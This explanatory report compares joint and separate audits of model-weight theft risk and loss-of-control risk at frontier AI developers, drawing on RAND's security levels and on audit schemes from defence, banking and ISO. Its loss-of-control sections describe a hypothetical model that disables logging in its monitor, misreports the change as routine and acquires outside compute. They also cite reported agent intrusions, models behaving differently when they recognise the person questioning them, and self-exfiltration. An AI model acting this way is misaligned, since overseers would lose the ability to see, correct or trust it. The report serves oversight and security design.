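# Separate or Joint Audits of Theft Risk and Loss-of-Control Risk at Frontier AI Developers

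## The two risks, the two audits and four ways to divide them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI models that are at or near the most capable in existence. Outsiders now ask for independent audits of two risks at these companies. Someone may steal or tamper with a model, or the company may lose control of it. Whether the same body should audit both risks is an open question, and few authors have argued it directly.

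AI models keep improving, so any definition of the frontier needs a cut-off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets it at one year behind the state of the art. The paper includes companies that train models above that cut-off from scratch or substantially extend them, and excludes those that only build products on another company's model.

### Theft and espionage

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, which developers call the model weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step against huge amounts of data, so the finished file holds the product of that data, the computing power and the engineers' work. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the words and word fragments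 that a model processes. Both models are old by now, but the gap between training and running costs explains why anyone would rather copy a model than train one.

The copy works as well as the original because identical numbers produce identical computations. To use it, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the network into which the numbers fit). RAND notes that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The owner keeps the original, so nothing is visibly missing, and nobody can recall a copy once it has spread. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

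Theft and espionage risk is the risk that criminals, rivals, states or insiders copy, sabotage or spy on a developer's models and secrets. For example, a foreign intelligence service might recruit an engineer who maintains the machines that store a developer's model weights. Over several weeks, the engineer could send the weights out in pieces too small to set off an alarm. The service could then run the model on its own computers, where the developer's filters would no longer block dangerous requests and its staff could not close a suspicious account. A saboteur in the same job might instead alter the training data so that the next model misbehaves whenever its input contains a chosen phrase.

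### Loss of control

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot detect or stop in time. Brundage and colleagues distinguish a passive form, in which people can no longer monitor or correct the system, from an active form, in which the system resists their oversight.

Loss of control can occur without an intruder. Suppose a developer has its newest model write and test code for the next one, with the permissions of a staff engineer. Training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, and a monitoring program keeps interrupting its work. The model changes the program's settings so that one class of actions no longer appears in the records, logs the change as routine maintenance, and opens accounts on outside machines to get more computing power. Staff find out weeks later, when the owner of one of those machines complains.

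There is disagreement about how close real systems are to loss of control. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert review of the evidence, links loss of control to abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. The report's experts judged that systems were not yet capable of such scenarios, Computer Weekly reported. That summer, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own through software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is a plaintiff's claim, and an incident from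 which a company recovers is much less serious than a system that nobody can stop. Still, the February judgement now looks too dated to justify putting off checks.

### Why the difference matters to an auditor

An auditor of theft risk considers who wants the weights, what they can afford and whom they could bribe. The model is the thing to protect and plays no part in the attack. An auditor of loss-of-control risk must allow for the possibility that the model itself is the adversary, which affects how far test results can be trusted. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that frontier models adjusted their behaviour to the person they believed they were talking to, and gave more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI companies. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, and that older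 models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones no longer do. An inspector of door locks can safely assume that a lock works the same way when nobody is inspecting it. These findings undercut that assumption for models, though they do not show that models deceive their examiners on purpose.

The two risks overlap. If a model copies its own weights to an outside machine, the weights are stolen, but by the model rather than a person. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* puts the check against this under security audits, although Apollo itself specialises in testing models for deception. Conversely, the saboteur's model with its hidden trigger acts against its developer, but on a person's instructions.

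### Misuse, the third risk

Misuse is a danger from customers. Someone with an ordinary account asks a model for help with a biological or chemical weapon or a cyberattack, and the model provides it. No one has stolen anything, and the model has done what its user wanted. To judge how useful that help is, an auditor needs biologists, chemists or specialists in offensive hacking. A network security team or a team that studies deceptive models may not have these experts.

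Lawmakers often put misuse and loss of control under one heading, "catastrophic risk". California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, which is the model for several others, defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the scenarios the definition covers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from its developer's control. Theft of the weights is not among them. The law deals with attacks on models elsewhere, in its list of incidents that developers must report. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*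 shows that tampering with a model and loss of control are separate entries in that list.

An auditor hired to examine only catastrophic risk in this sense would therefore examine misuse and loss of control together, and might consider theft only as far as it leads to one of them. Theft often leads to misuse, because whoever holds stolen weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Misuse is therefore relevant to both audits, but the main comparison here is between theft and loss of control.

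### What an audit is

An audit has four parts: a claim or standard, evidence, an independent judgement of whether the evidence supports the claim or meets the standard, and a report of that judgement to people who will rely on it, such as a board of directors, an insurer, a customer or a government. A third-party auditor is not part of the audited company or its customers.

A security audit is an outside check of a developer's defences against theft, espionage and tampering. The developer might claim that only a few dozen named employees can read the model weights and that nobody could copy them out unnoticed. To check this, the auditor compares the list of names with the actual permissions on the machines, reads access logs, interviews staff, and may hire people to attempt a break-in.

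In a loss-of-control audit, an outsider checks a developer's claim that its AI systems will not escape its control. The developer usually makes that claim in a risk report, a written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards suffice. The auditor looks at how the company trained the model, how the model behaved in tests and in daily work inside the company, and whether monitoring would have caught any misbehavior. According to ITPro, Apollo has an assignment of this kind at OpenAI, which is to judge whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the existing safeguards would detect it. Security auditors can draw on decades of written standards, but Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves, so auditors must often judge a developer against its own claim.

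An auditor's judgement is worth little if it is reviewing its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that a firm that helped to design the controls under review deserves suspicion, and that readers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it, but both points hold for any buyer of an audit.

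People use several neighbouring words as if they meant the same thing.

In a model evaluation, testers measure a model's performance, for example by giving it a hundred hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. An auditor may use the result as evidence, but cannot tell from the count alone whether the company acts on the result, or whether the tested model is the one that matters. Developers keep many versions, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an internal tool can have broader permissions than the public product that everyone tests. A clean result on the public product can therefore be accurate but misleading about the internal tool.

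A certificate is a short statement that an organisation or product met a named standard on a certain date. It usually follows an audit and leaves out most of the reasoning, which makes it convenient for a purchasing department. Certificates also become outdated, so a new scheme for AI agents that Desai mentions combines a certificate, AIUC-1, with quarterly retesting.

Because a regulator's inspection rests on state power, an inspector can typically demand entry and documents without the company's agreement, and the regulator can impose fines or order changes. An auditor normally works under a contract with the company and can do neither. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says outside testers in general "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI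 Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

### Four arrangements

The auditors may have an overseer, a body that sets standards for auditors, approves them to do audits and can exclude them. When overseers are included, there are four main ways to divide the two audits.

| Arrangement | Who examines the developer | Who answers for the result | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single auditor | One organisation audits both risks with its own staff | That organisation | A garage tests a car's brakes, lights and exhaust and issues one result |
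| Lead auditor with specialists | One organisation, plus others that it brings in for the parts it cannot do | The lead auditor, who signs the report | A surveyor reports on a house and calls in an electrician for the wiring |
| Separate auditors, one overseer | A different organisation for each risk | Each auditor for its own report, under the same overseer | A surgeon and an anaesthetist work on one patient, and the same medical board licenses both |
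| Separate auditors, separate overseers | A different organisation for each risk | Each auditor for its own report, under its own overseer and standards | An accountant checks a restaurant's books and a gas engineer its boiler, and each answers to a different professional body |

Most published positions on this choice have to be inferred from audit designs made for other purposes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the company as a whole, and recommend subcontractors or consortia where one organisation lacks the expertise. That is closest to a lead auditor with specialists. They also propose a single overseer, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Apollo Research considers it desirable for auditing organisations to specialise, and suggests that cybersecurity firms or even intelligence agencies may be best placed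 to handle security audits. This points to separate auditors and, if one of them is an intelligence agency, probably to separate overseers, though Apollo does not discuss this. Desai observes that people who test models and people who examine a company's internal controls bring different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. All four arrangements could accommodate that, though a single auditor would have to be large enough to employ both groups.

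Choosing an arrangement means weighing how many failures it catches against the secrets it exposes and the money it costs. Auditors can miss a failure because they lack the skill to recognise it, which favours specialists. They can also miss it because neither auditor's assignment covers all of it. In the earlier scenario, where the model worked with an engineer's permissions, a security auditor who reads the access logs finds a valid account doing permitted things, while a loss-of-control auditor who reads only the model's test results never sees the logs. Someone with both sets of records might have connected them. But a single auditor's blind spot would affect the review of both risks, and Apollo argues for several auditors working at the same time because overlapping audits are more likely to catch a risk before it does harm.

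The need to protect secrets also complicates the choice. A security auditor learns where the defences are weak, and a loss-of-control auditor learns how the company trains its models and what its monitoring misses, all of which would be valuable to a spy. A single auditor would hold both sets of secrets, making it a more attractive target. Using separate auditors means more people know something, but each organisation knows less unless the two share files. Neither arrangement is clearly cheaper. Two teams may double the expense by interviewing the same engineers and reading the same records, but a single auditor has to employ two kinds of scarce expert.

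All this became practical in autumn 2026, when leading developers and the US president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff. The accord is a voluntary pledge that includes outside checks of the companies' safeguards, but it establishes no common auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. Desai adds that it does not define who is qualified to do the work.

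## What an audit against theft and espionage checks, and who can do it

### Assets and attackers

A security audit starts with a list of what someone might steal or damage. At a frontier AI developer, the list includes at least the model weights, the code that trains and runs the models, the research secrets behind them, and users' data. The auditor also needs to know where every copy is kept, because a thief needs only one and will look for the worst-guarded. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's own use of its models, the service that customers reach over the internet, and installations that another organisation runs itself.

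Some of those copies belong to models that the public never sees, so an inventory of released products would miss them. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on developers' defences, staff use versions without safeguards in safety tests, and researchers train other versions to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour.

The developer and the auditor then agree on the attacker that the defences should resist. The auditor needs this to judge whether a control is good enough. For example, a locked server room stops a burglar but not a technician bribed by a foreign intelligence service. The usual scale of attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues, who interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025)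 describes the study as "very influential" on the companies' policies. Painter works at METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and advises companies on such policies.

The scale sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind one operation. Each security level (SL) is the protection that would probably stop the matching class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on research secrets, uses the same definitions. The table abridges them.

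| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Login with a second factor; a record of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; an outside review and break-in test |
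| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff reach the weights only through interfaces that resist copying; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
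| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Weights on an isolated network or in purpose-built secure hardware; eight independent layers |

The most capable states can each run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, so a company with a model that states want should expect to face one.

RAND's 2024 study also lists 38 routes by which an attacker could access the weights, in nine categories. Fifteen are ordinary digital attacks, such as using stolen passwords or exploiting unpatched software, and five are specific to AI. The other 18 involve buildings, suppliers, intercepted signals and people, and include a planted job candidate and an armed break-in. The three weaker classes of attacker probably can't use eight of the 38 routes, so a company that has never planned for attacks by states may have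 no defence against those eight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 routes to research secrets, including six new ones, such as drawing an employee out in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

All of this is based on expert judgement, and RAND says its lists of controls are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the upper ones. Some thought SL3 defences would hold against anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale also covers less than a full security audit. The 2024 study deals with theft of the weights and leaves out sabotage, and the follow-up rates the protection of research secrets separately. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research secrets at level 2, so an auditor who is told "we are at SL3"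 has to ask which asset the developer means.

### Checking the controls

After identifying the asset and the attacker, the auditor works out which controls the developer needs. Suppose a developer claims SL3 for its weights. SL3 covers attacks by insiders, so the developer cannot rely on trusting the engineers who work with the weights. One of RAND's solutions is to give them software that accepts requests and returns only the model's output. If that software included a function that returned a single weight, an engineer could copy the whole model by calling it enough times. The auditor would have to read the code to notice this, because the written access policy would look fine.

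Checking that the controls exist is the most routine part of the audit, and general security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 cover much of it. The auditor inspects settings, searches the network for stray copies of the weights, and tests whether exceptions let people bypass the controls. For example, the developer may require two people to approve every change to the code that protects the weights, but the software may still have an override that lets one person make a change alone.

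A control that works on the day of the visit may have been off for months beforehand, so the auditor samples records from a longer period, perhaps the past 12 months. At SL3, RAND expects production systems to install critical security updates within seven days, so the auditor can pick 50 updates and compare their release and installation dates. The auditor can also check how soon former employees lost their access. These checks depend on accurate records, which is why RAND asks for logs that accept new entries but do not let anyone edit old ones.

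Testers then try to break into the system. At SL2, RAND asks for an accredited outside organisation to do this and to review the system. At SL3, the team should be excellent and well funded, and should have the system's design, its source code and an employee's login, since the real attacker may be an employee. The testers attack each of the two layers of defence separately, and RAND counts the whole system as failed if either layer fails, even if the other would have stopped the thief. For SL4, testers also place a program next to the weights that keeps trying to copy itself to the internet, while a human team looks for less obvious ways out.

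The auditor's report should name the asset tested, the attacker considered, the period covered and anything the developer put off limits. If the developer excluded its cloud provider from the test, readers can conclude nothing about it. Details of open weaknesses should go only to the people who have to fix them. After the repairs, the auditor repeats the attacks that succeeded. The developer also needs a new audit when its systems change, because a new data centre or research tool can give attackers a new route.

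### An example: limiting outgoing data

Because the weights are a large file, a developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. A model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief can copy that in about 4.4 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit a second. At 10 megabits a second, the copy takes about 18.5 days, which gives the security team much more time to notice.

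Before relying on the 18.5-day figure, an auditor has to ask how much of the file a thief needs. RAND advises developers to assume 4 bits per weight instead of 16, because models compressed this much still perform well. That cuts the time to 4.6 days. RAND also thinks a quarter of the weights could be dangerous on its own, because many models are made up of partly separate "experts". Stealing a quarter of the compressed weights would take about 28 hours. RAND therefore suggests setting limits as if the file were at most a tenth of its actual size.

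The limit also has to apply to all connections combined. Ten lines at 10 megabits a second each bring the time for a full copy back under two days, and a thief can avoid the limit entirely by copying a backup kept in a building without one. The auditor also checks what enforces the limit, because an intruder with administrator rights can change a software setting but can't speed up a low-capacity cable that way. Staff sometimes need to make full copies for good reasons, such as opening a new data centre, so the auditor checks who can approve this and whether several people must agree. Finally, the delay is useful only if someone notices the theft and stops it in time. The most direct test is to send out a dummy file of the same size and measure how long staff take to react.

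A limit of 10 megabits a second is far too high by RAND's standards anyway, because it lets out almost 40 terabytes a year, enough for about 20 full copies of the weights. RAND's example for SL4 caps the yearly total at 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For this model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits a second. Everything that one protected site sends out would have to fit within that limit, which is roughly 500 words of plain text a second. The tightness of such limits helps to explain why RAND's experts disagreed about them. Some thought they would be a very useful defence and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

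Even a perfect limit on outgoing data would not stop every attack. A technician can carry a disk out of the building. Someone with many customer accounts can collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them, which is called distillation. An intruder can use the model without copying it, and a saboteur needs to send data in rather than out. Research secrets are too small for the limit to matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one, and a page of text would pass through the 10-megabit connection in about 2 milliseconds.

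### Where developers stand

There is little public evidence about how secure developers are. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary rather than an audit, estimates that frontier developers are at roughly SL3, which means they are ready for attacks by criminals and insiders but not by states. It credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4, based on the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic lets only approved programs run and limits outgoing data, but it enforces that limit in its network rather than in hardware.

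OpenAI has published less detail. In its Preparedness Framework, the company promises additional security for models that have reached, or are expected to reach, its "Critical" level of capability, even if it never releases them. The commentary calls the plans for those measures vague or missing. An auditor cannot test such a promise until the company turns it into specific controls.

SL3 is already demanding for a small company. RAND expects a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the staff, whichever is larger. Painter mentions companies that reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and one person told him the required security might occupy an entire team of 30.

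In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that developers would need help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offers a design for strongly isolated sites that run finished models and have one-way data connections. RAND thinks developers could build these sites with proven technology. But the sites would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

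The leaks that have become public did not require a state's resources. The one or two leaked models that RAND counts came from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds four incidents. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. In March 2026, a wrong setting in Anthropic's content management system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model earlier than planned, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself on the day Anthropic began a limited release.

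The commentary does not report that anyone copied weights in these four incidents, and limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights would not have prevented any of them. The incidents fit the finding of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even amateurs can exploit exposed passwords and incorrect settings. However, known cases are a skewed sample, because careless leaks tend to come to light and skilled thieves have good reason to keep quiet.

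### The people an audit needs

Intrusion testers break into software and networks, and for SL3 RAND looks for people with a record of finding and exploiting flaws. Cloud and hardware specialists judge, for example, whether the protected zone inside a chip would resist an attacker with physical access. In 2024, RAND noted that those in the graphics processors that run AI models did not. Physical security specialists try the doors and search for hidden devices. Vetting specialists examine how the developer screens its staff, which at SL3 means extensive checks every six months for anyone with access to the weights. Counter-intelligence specialists know how foreign intelligence services recruit, plant or blackmail employees. The team also needs someone who understands AI models well enough to know that a compressed quarter of the weights may be worth stealing.

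Few firms are likely to employ all of these people, so a security audit at SL3 or above would often need a lead auditor who brings in specialists, even if the audit does not cover loss of control.

### What a private auditor cannot know

People who know what states can do are much harder to hire. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A private auditor who designs tests from published cases is therefore preparing only for attacks that somebody caught. A record with no known breaches doesn't show that a developer is secure, because intruders of this kind usually go undiscovered for years. Estimating what an attack would cost doesn't help much either, because an intelligence service that already has a tool for breaking into a common browser spends very little to use it again.

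The tests are also too small to imitate the most capable attackers. Ten people with two months can imitate a criminal group, but RAND's highest class of attacker has 1,000 specialists, years to work, and methods ahead of public knowledge. It can also do things a private tester cannot lawfully do, such as intercept phone and internet traffic or threaten an employee.

A private auditor can still prove that a defence fails. If ten testers extract the weights within two months, the developer is not at SL4, regardless of its documentation. If the testers fail, that is useful evidence that the developer meets SL3, but weak evidence that it meets any higher level.

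Experienced people narrow this gap. For SL4, RAND asks for outside testers with a proven record against capable foreign intelligence services, which assumes that companies can hire such a team. Painter says that developers already employ many people who are used to protecting products such as email from foreign states, but he also reports a debate about whether a company can keep a state out or only delay it. Former officers do not automatically receive current warnings, such as which supplier a foreign service has just compromised or which engineer it is trying to recruit, and an auditor usually needs a government's help to get them.

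Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, sketch three ways to enforce security standards at AI developers. The first two, an industry certificate and an authorisation to supply the US government, would rely on periodic audits by outside assessors. Only the third, mandatory standards under a government regulator, includes break-in tests by the government and aims to protect against attacks by states. They suggest that even without such a scheme, the government could share intelligence with developers and give them more access to its own testers and staff vetting. Their designs imply that private auditors can handle the lower security levels alone but need the government's help with the upper ones. A private firm could lead an audit at SL4 if the government either cleared some of the firm's staff to see the relevant intelligence or carried out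 the part of the test that requires it.

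## Security-audit standards in other high-risk industries

Outsiders have checked the defences of banks, power companies and government suppliers for decades. Seven schemes show the range of rules on who may carry out these checks, who approves the auditors, how often they come and what a company loses by failing.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's report on how a company, such as a payroll service, protects the data it handles for others. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security across an organisation. FedRAMP is the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers suppliers of the US Department of Defense. The NERC CIP standards, written by the industry body NERC, protect the North American power grid. Under the TIBER-EU programme, European central banks test banks with realistic simulated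 attacks. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made similar tests compulsory for financial firms that supervisors select. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock armed attacks on nuclear power plants.

| Scheme | What the auditor attests | Who audits | Who admits the auditor | How often | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls were well designed on one date (Type 1), or also worked over a period of months (Type 2) | A licensed accounting firm | US state accountancy boards; the profession adds peer review | Usually yearly | A critical opinion that customers will read |
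| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company's system for managing security meets the standard | An accredited certification body | A national accreditation body | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | Suspension or loss of the certificate |
| FedRAMP | A cloud service meets the federal controls for its impact level | A recognised third-party assessor | The FedRAMP office, relying on an accreditation body | Yearly, with scans in between | Loss of authorisation, and with it federal customers |
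| CMMC | A supplier has the required controls in place | By design, the supplier, an outside assessor or the government, depending on the level; since July 2026, mainly the supplier | The Cyber AB, a private body working under the department's rules | Level 1 yearly; higher levels every three years | No contract; fraud claims for false statements |
| NERC CIP | A power company complies with mandatory standards | Regional bodies acting for NERC | NERC, under a federal energy regulator | Every three years for the main grid operators; by risk for others | Fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day |
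| TIBER-EU and DORA | The test followed the rules, whether or not the bank resisted the attack | Specialist intelligence and attack teams | No central body; the bank hires them against set criteria | Normally at least every three years | A repair plan that the supervisor follows up |
| Mock attacks on US nuclear plants | The guards can stop an attack of a defined strength | NRC inspectors with a trained attack force | The NRC itself | At least every three years | Immediate corrections and possible penalties |

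The second column shows that two audits may have little in common. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. An AI developer could therefore hold a valid certificate that covers its customer service but not the machines that train its models. A power company cannot make this choice under NERC CIP, because the standards are legally binding and specify the controls. Only the bank tests and the nuclear exercises use a realistic attack as the main part of the audit.

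### Defence suppliers: outside assessors, then a pause

The US Department of Defense shares technical drawings and other sensitive but unclassified information with tens of thousands of suppliers. At first, it trusted them to report on their own security. Mitch and colleagues recount that in 2019, government auditors examined a sample of suppliers and found logins without a second factor, poor handling of software flaws and badly protected information. The department then turned to outside assessors.

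Under CMMC, a supplier's level depends on the information it holds. Level 1 covers ordinary contract information not meant for the public. The supplier checks itself against 15 basic requirements each year and must meet them all. Level 2 covers more sensitive material, such as those drawings, and has 110 requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Depending on the contract, the supplier either assesses itself every three years or hires an accredited assessor. The Department of War gives a Level 2 supplier up to 180 days to close some gaps. A supplier that fails to confirm its compliance each year loses its status.

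Level 3 is for information that the most capable attackers are likely to want, and the department's own assessment centre assesses suppliers at this level. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), a supplier must first have a final Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor. The firm also cites the department's cost estimates for small businesses at Level 3: $2.7 million to set up the controls and $490,000 a year to maintain them, on top of the Level 2 costs. Because a private firm has already checked the basic controls, the government's scarce specialists can concentrate on the difficult ones. The same order, with private assessment first and government assessment second, would suit an AI scheme in which the government takes over at SL4.

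The scheme also sets strict rules for its assessors. An assessment firm must pass a government check of its own systems and a review of its foreign ownership, which makes sense because it will hold a list of every client's weaknesses. Assessors may not help assess a client that they helped prepare for assessment within the previous three years.

None of these outside assessments is currently compulsory. The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases, which are distinct from its levels. Phase 1, with self-assessments only, began in November 2025. Phase 2 would have brought in outside assessors on 10 November 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) gives the planned start dates of the last two phases as November 2027 for government assessments and November 2028 for all contracts.

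On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 and began a review. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reports that a companion memorandum told officials to remove outside and government assessments from tenders and existing contracts. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* stresses that suppliers' security duties stay the same, and the department can still inspect selected suppliers itself. The pause was still in force on 18 November, when small suppliers testified in Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

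Cost and delay drove the decision. One witness at that hearing runs a five-person company that had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, repairs and a Level 2 assessment. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* describes suppliers who were thinking of leaving defence work because of such bills and long waits for an auditor. Poireault (2026), in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*, reports that about 80,000 firms would have needed an outside assessment. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reports that only around 100 assessors were available. On those figures, each assessor would have had to finish about five assessments a week to see every firm once in three years.

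The department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wants a scheme that relies less on the state of a company's defences on a single day. By late October the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

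The Cyber AB, which authorises CMMC's assessors, defends the scheme's private, market-based approach as "the converse of bureaucracy". MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2 per cent of suppliers surveyed by the assessment firm Redspin in summer 2026 already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards certification. Only 10.6 per cent of subcontractors said that the larger companies they supply had paused their own CMMC demands, although most had heard nothing either way. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so its results should be read with some caution, but they suggest that large customers can keep an audit scheme going after a government withdraws.

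The pause shows that the scheme was too slow and expensive for small firms, but not that self-assessment works better than it did in 2019. In November 2026 two related aerospace suppliers, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle claims that they had misreported their security and lacked required plans and controls. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government's allegations covered 2018 to 2024 and identified no breach. A settlement of that size may deter other suppliers, but if the allegations are right, nobody corrected the reports for years. If an AI developer's reports were equally wrong, its model weights could be stolen long before a court heard the case.

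### Banks: attacks on live systems

In a threat-led test, hired attackers imitate the criminals or states most likely to target a particular bank. They attack the live systems that the bank's customers use. Testing a copy would be safer, but the copy would probably lack the forgotten accounts and hastily granted security exceptions that real intruders exploit.

The supervisor decides which banks need a test and approves the scope, which must include essential functions such as payments. A small control team inside the bank organises the test. The staff who defend the network don't know about it, so they react as they would to a real attack.

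An outside intelligence provider then studies the bank. It might learn that a criminal group has been attacking payment systems at similar banks, and that an administrator's old password is for sale online. The provider turns such findings into attack scenarios, and the control team picks at least three. A separate group of attackers then spends at least 12 weeks trying to carry them out. Because other people wrote the scenarios, the attackers cannot choose ones that suit their existing tools.

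If the attackers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an employee's login. Otherwise the attackers might spend all 12 weeks on a strong outer defence, and nobody would learn whether the inner defences work. The control team can also stop the test if it endangers the bank's services.

Afterwards, attackers and defenders review the attack step by step, and the bank draws up a repair plan. The supervisor's own test managers follow the whole process, which no public official does for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. The supervisor then confirms in writing that the test followed the rules. A bank can receive that confirmation even if the attackers reached every target, because the test's purpose is to find weaknesses.

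DORA lets some banks use their own staff as attackers, but they must hire outsiders for at least every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always hire outsiders. All of these banks must use an outside intelligence provider for every test.

For an AI developer, one scenario could be the theft of a dummy file that stands in for the weights. Because the intelligence stage is separate, a government agency could also help by writing or correcting the scenarios without telling the attackers how it knows what a foreign service would try.

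### ISO: different skills, one visit

ISO, the international standards organisation, has already had to decide whether one auditor may examine both security and AI. It publishes ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and effects on people, and corrects problems. The certifier checks that this management system exists and that staff use it, but does not have to find out whether a particular model would evade its monitoring, so the certificate cannot replace a loss-of-control audit.

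ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for anyone who certifies a management system, and ISO adds special rules for each subject. ISO/IEC 27006-1 requires information-security audit teams to understand threats, technical controls and security management. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, requires AI-management audit teams to understand how people build and test AI systems, how those systems fail and whom they may harm. An auditor who qualifies for one subject does not automatically qualify for the other, but the certifier can put different specialists on the same team.

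One certifier may therefore hold accreditation for both standards and audit a company against both in a single visit. Under MD 11, a rule from the International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that accredit certifiers, the combined audit may be at most 20 per cent shorter than the two separate audits would be in total. If the security audit needs 10 days and the AI audit 8, the combined audit must last at least 14.4 days instead of 18.

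Even that reduction isn't automatic. It depends on how far the company has merged its two management systems, for example by using one process for internal reviews. It also depends on the auditors' qualifications. For two standards, MD 11's formula comes down to the share of the team that is qualified in both:

Share qualified in both = auditors qualified in both ÷ all auditors on the team

A team of one security specialist and one AI specialist scores zero, so it can expect little or no reduction. The score is 50 per cent if one of the two is qualified in both subjects and 100 per cent if both are.

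The 20 per cent limit is a safeguard against rushed audits, so it does not measure how much work the two audits share. But it suggests that accreditors expect only modest savings, mainly from people with both skills. If few people can audit both a developer's network and its models, a single auditor with two teams might save little time.

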